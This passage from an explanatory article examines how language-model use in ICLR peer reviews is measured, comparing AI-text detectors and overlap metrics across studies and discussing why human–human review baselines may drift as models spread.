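Detectors give different estimates of how many reviews involve a language model. For ICLR 2026, MELD flagged 44.6% of the reviews in Gusev's sample, and GigaCheck flagged 16.5%. Pangram's labels, which Baumann and colleagues used, put fully AI-generated reviews at 21%. Some of the difference comes from what each detector counts. In Gusev's tests, MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, while GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. A flag from MELD therefore doesn't show that a model supplied the criticisms. But the main result doesn't depend on MELD, because GigaCheck also gives a gap, of 5.4 points, for ICLR in 2026–2027.

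Overlap between reviews that MELD didn't flag also rose by 3.7 points, from 10.8% in 2026 to 14.5% in 2027. Overlap across all pairs rose by 9.3 points, and Gusev attributes the other 5.6 to flagged reviews, though as an arithmetic breakdown, not a causal estimate. Unflagged reviews may have become more alike because some reviewers ask a model for criticisms and write them up in their own words, which a text detector wouldn't identify. Gusev calls that explanation speculation, and the new form or other changes at ICLR could also have contributed.

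Gusev, the preprint's only author, states that two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote all of its code and text. A third model produced the measurements and three more checked the grouping, so human judgement played a smaller part than in Liang and colleagues' or Kim and colleagues' work. Gusev has released the code, reviews and extracted criticisms, so other researchers can check them. The most useful check would be for people to match a few hundred pairs of reviews from 2026 and 2027 without knowing the year.

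### Why overlap levels differ between studies

Liang and colleagues measured a 35.25% overlap between human reviewers on papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023. Gusev reported 10.0% and 10.8% for the same two conferences. Nearly all of those reviews predate ChatGPT, so the difference must come mainly from the methods.

Gusev and Liang's team used different denominators, which makes the gap between their results look smaller than it is. For the same matches, Gusev's overlap coefficient is always at least as high as the hit rate that Liang's team used. In Gusev's data for 2023, two reviews shared 0.49 problems on average and each listed 7.06, which would be a hit rate of about 7%.

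How comments were extracted explains part of the remaining difference. Liang's procedure found about 4.2 comments per review, so each shared comment was a larger fraction of the total. Dividing Gusev's 0.49 shared problems by 4.2 would give about 12%. Broader comments are also more likely to match.

The rest comes mostly from how strict the matching is. Liang's matcher accepted two comments that made largely the same point, while Luna could accept them only if one fix would clearly answer both. When Gusev counted criticisms of the same part of the paper as matches, the overlap for 2025 rose from 9.1% to 29.5%, although the reviews were the same. *MARG* also used a strict matcher and got a human hit rate of only 12.00%.

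Kim and colleagues' figure of 25.8% lies between these levels. They also used a strict rule, but they split the reviews by hand, and Luna found an average of three more criticisms per review in the same set. The overlap also varied with the model, from 10.9% to 14.8% when four models followed Gusev's instructions on the same sample of papers.

A model that scores 30% in one study may be no better than one that scores 10% in another. Figures can be safely compared only if they come from the same study and use the same extraction, matcher and denominator, and preferably the same papers. Even then, the comparison can be wrong if the matcher treats the groups being compared differently. For every 100 matches found by the majority vote of the other models, Luna found 87 on papers with no flagged reviews and 101 on papers with several. This difference could exaggerate the rise over time as unflagged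 papers become rarer. It probably isn't the main cause of the rise, because on a smaller sample the other three models found rises of 7.9 to 9.6 points, while Luna found 7.0.

### A baseline that changes over time

Repeating the Stanford comparison on ICLR 2027 papers would test a model against many reviewers who had probably used one. Reviewers who use models repeat each other more, which raises the human–human baseline. The model would probably also match their comments more often, especially if they had used the same model. Its score could therefore rise without its reviews improving, and reaching the baseline would no longer mean that it behaved like an independent expert.

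Public reviews can also become training data. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on ICLR reviews from 2018–2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained successors on different mixtures of official and generated reviews, and each successor wrote three reviews of each of 2,000 papers. The average distance between the embeddings of reviews of the same paper was 0.159 for the successor trained on no generated reviews and 0.142 for the one trained only on generated reviews. That is a fall in distance of about 11%, which Ho and colleagues describe as the reviews being about 11% more similar, but cosine similarity rose by only about 2%, from 0.841 to 0.858. The effect on text similarity is small, the model is much weaker than the ones reviewers now use, and the study didn't count shared criticisms.

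Researchers could keep the human baseline stable by using reviews from before ChatGPT, as Liang and colleagues did for ICLR. But newer models may have been trained on those reviews, so a model's comment could match a human one because of memorization. Recent reviews avoid that problem but may contain model-written criticism that no detector can identify. A new study could instead recruit people who agree to review without a model, using papers whose reviews have never been public.
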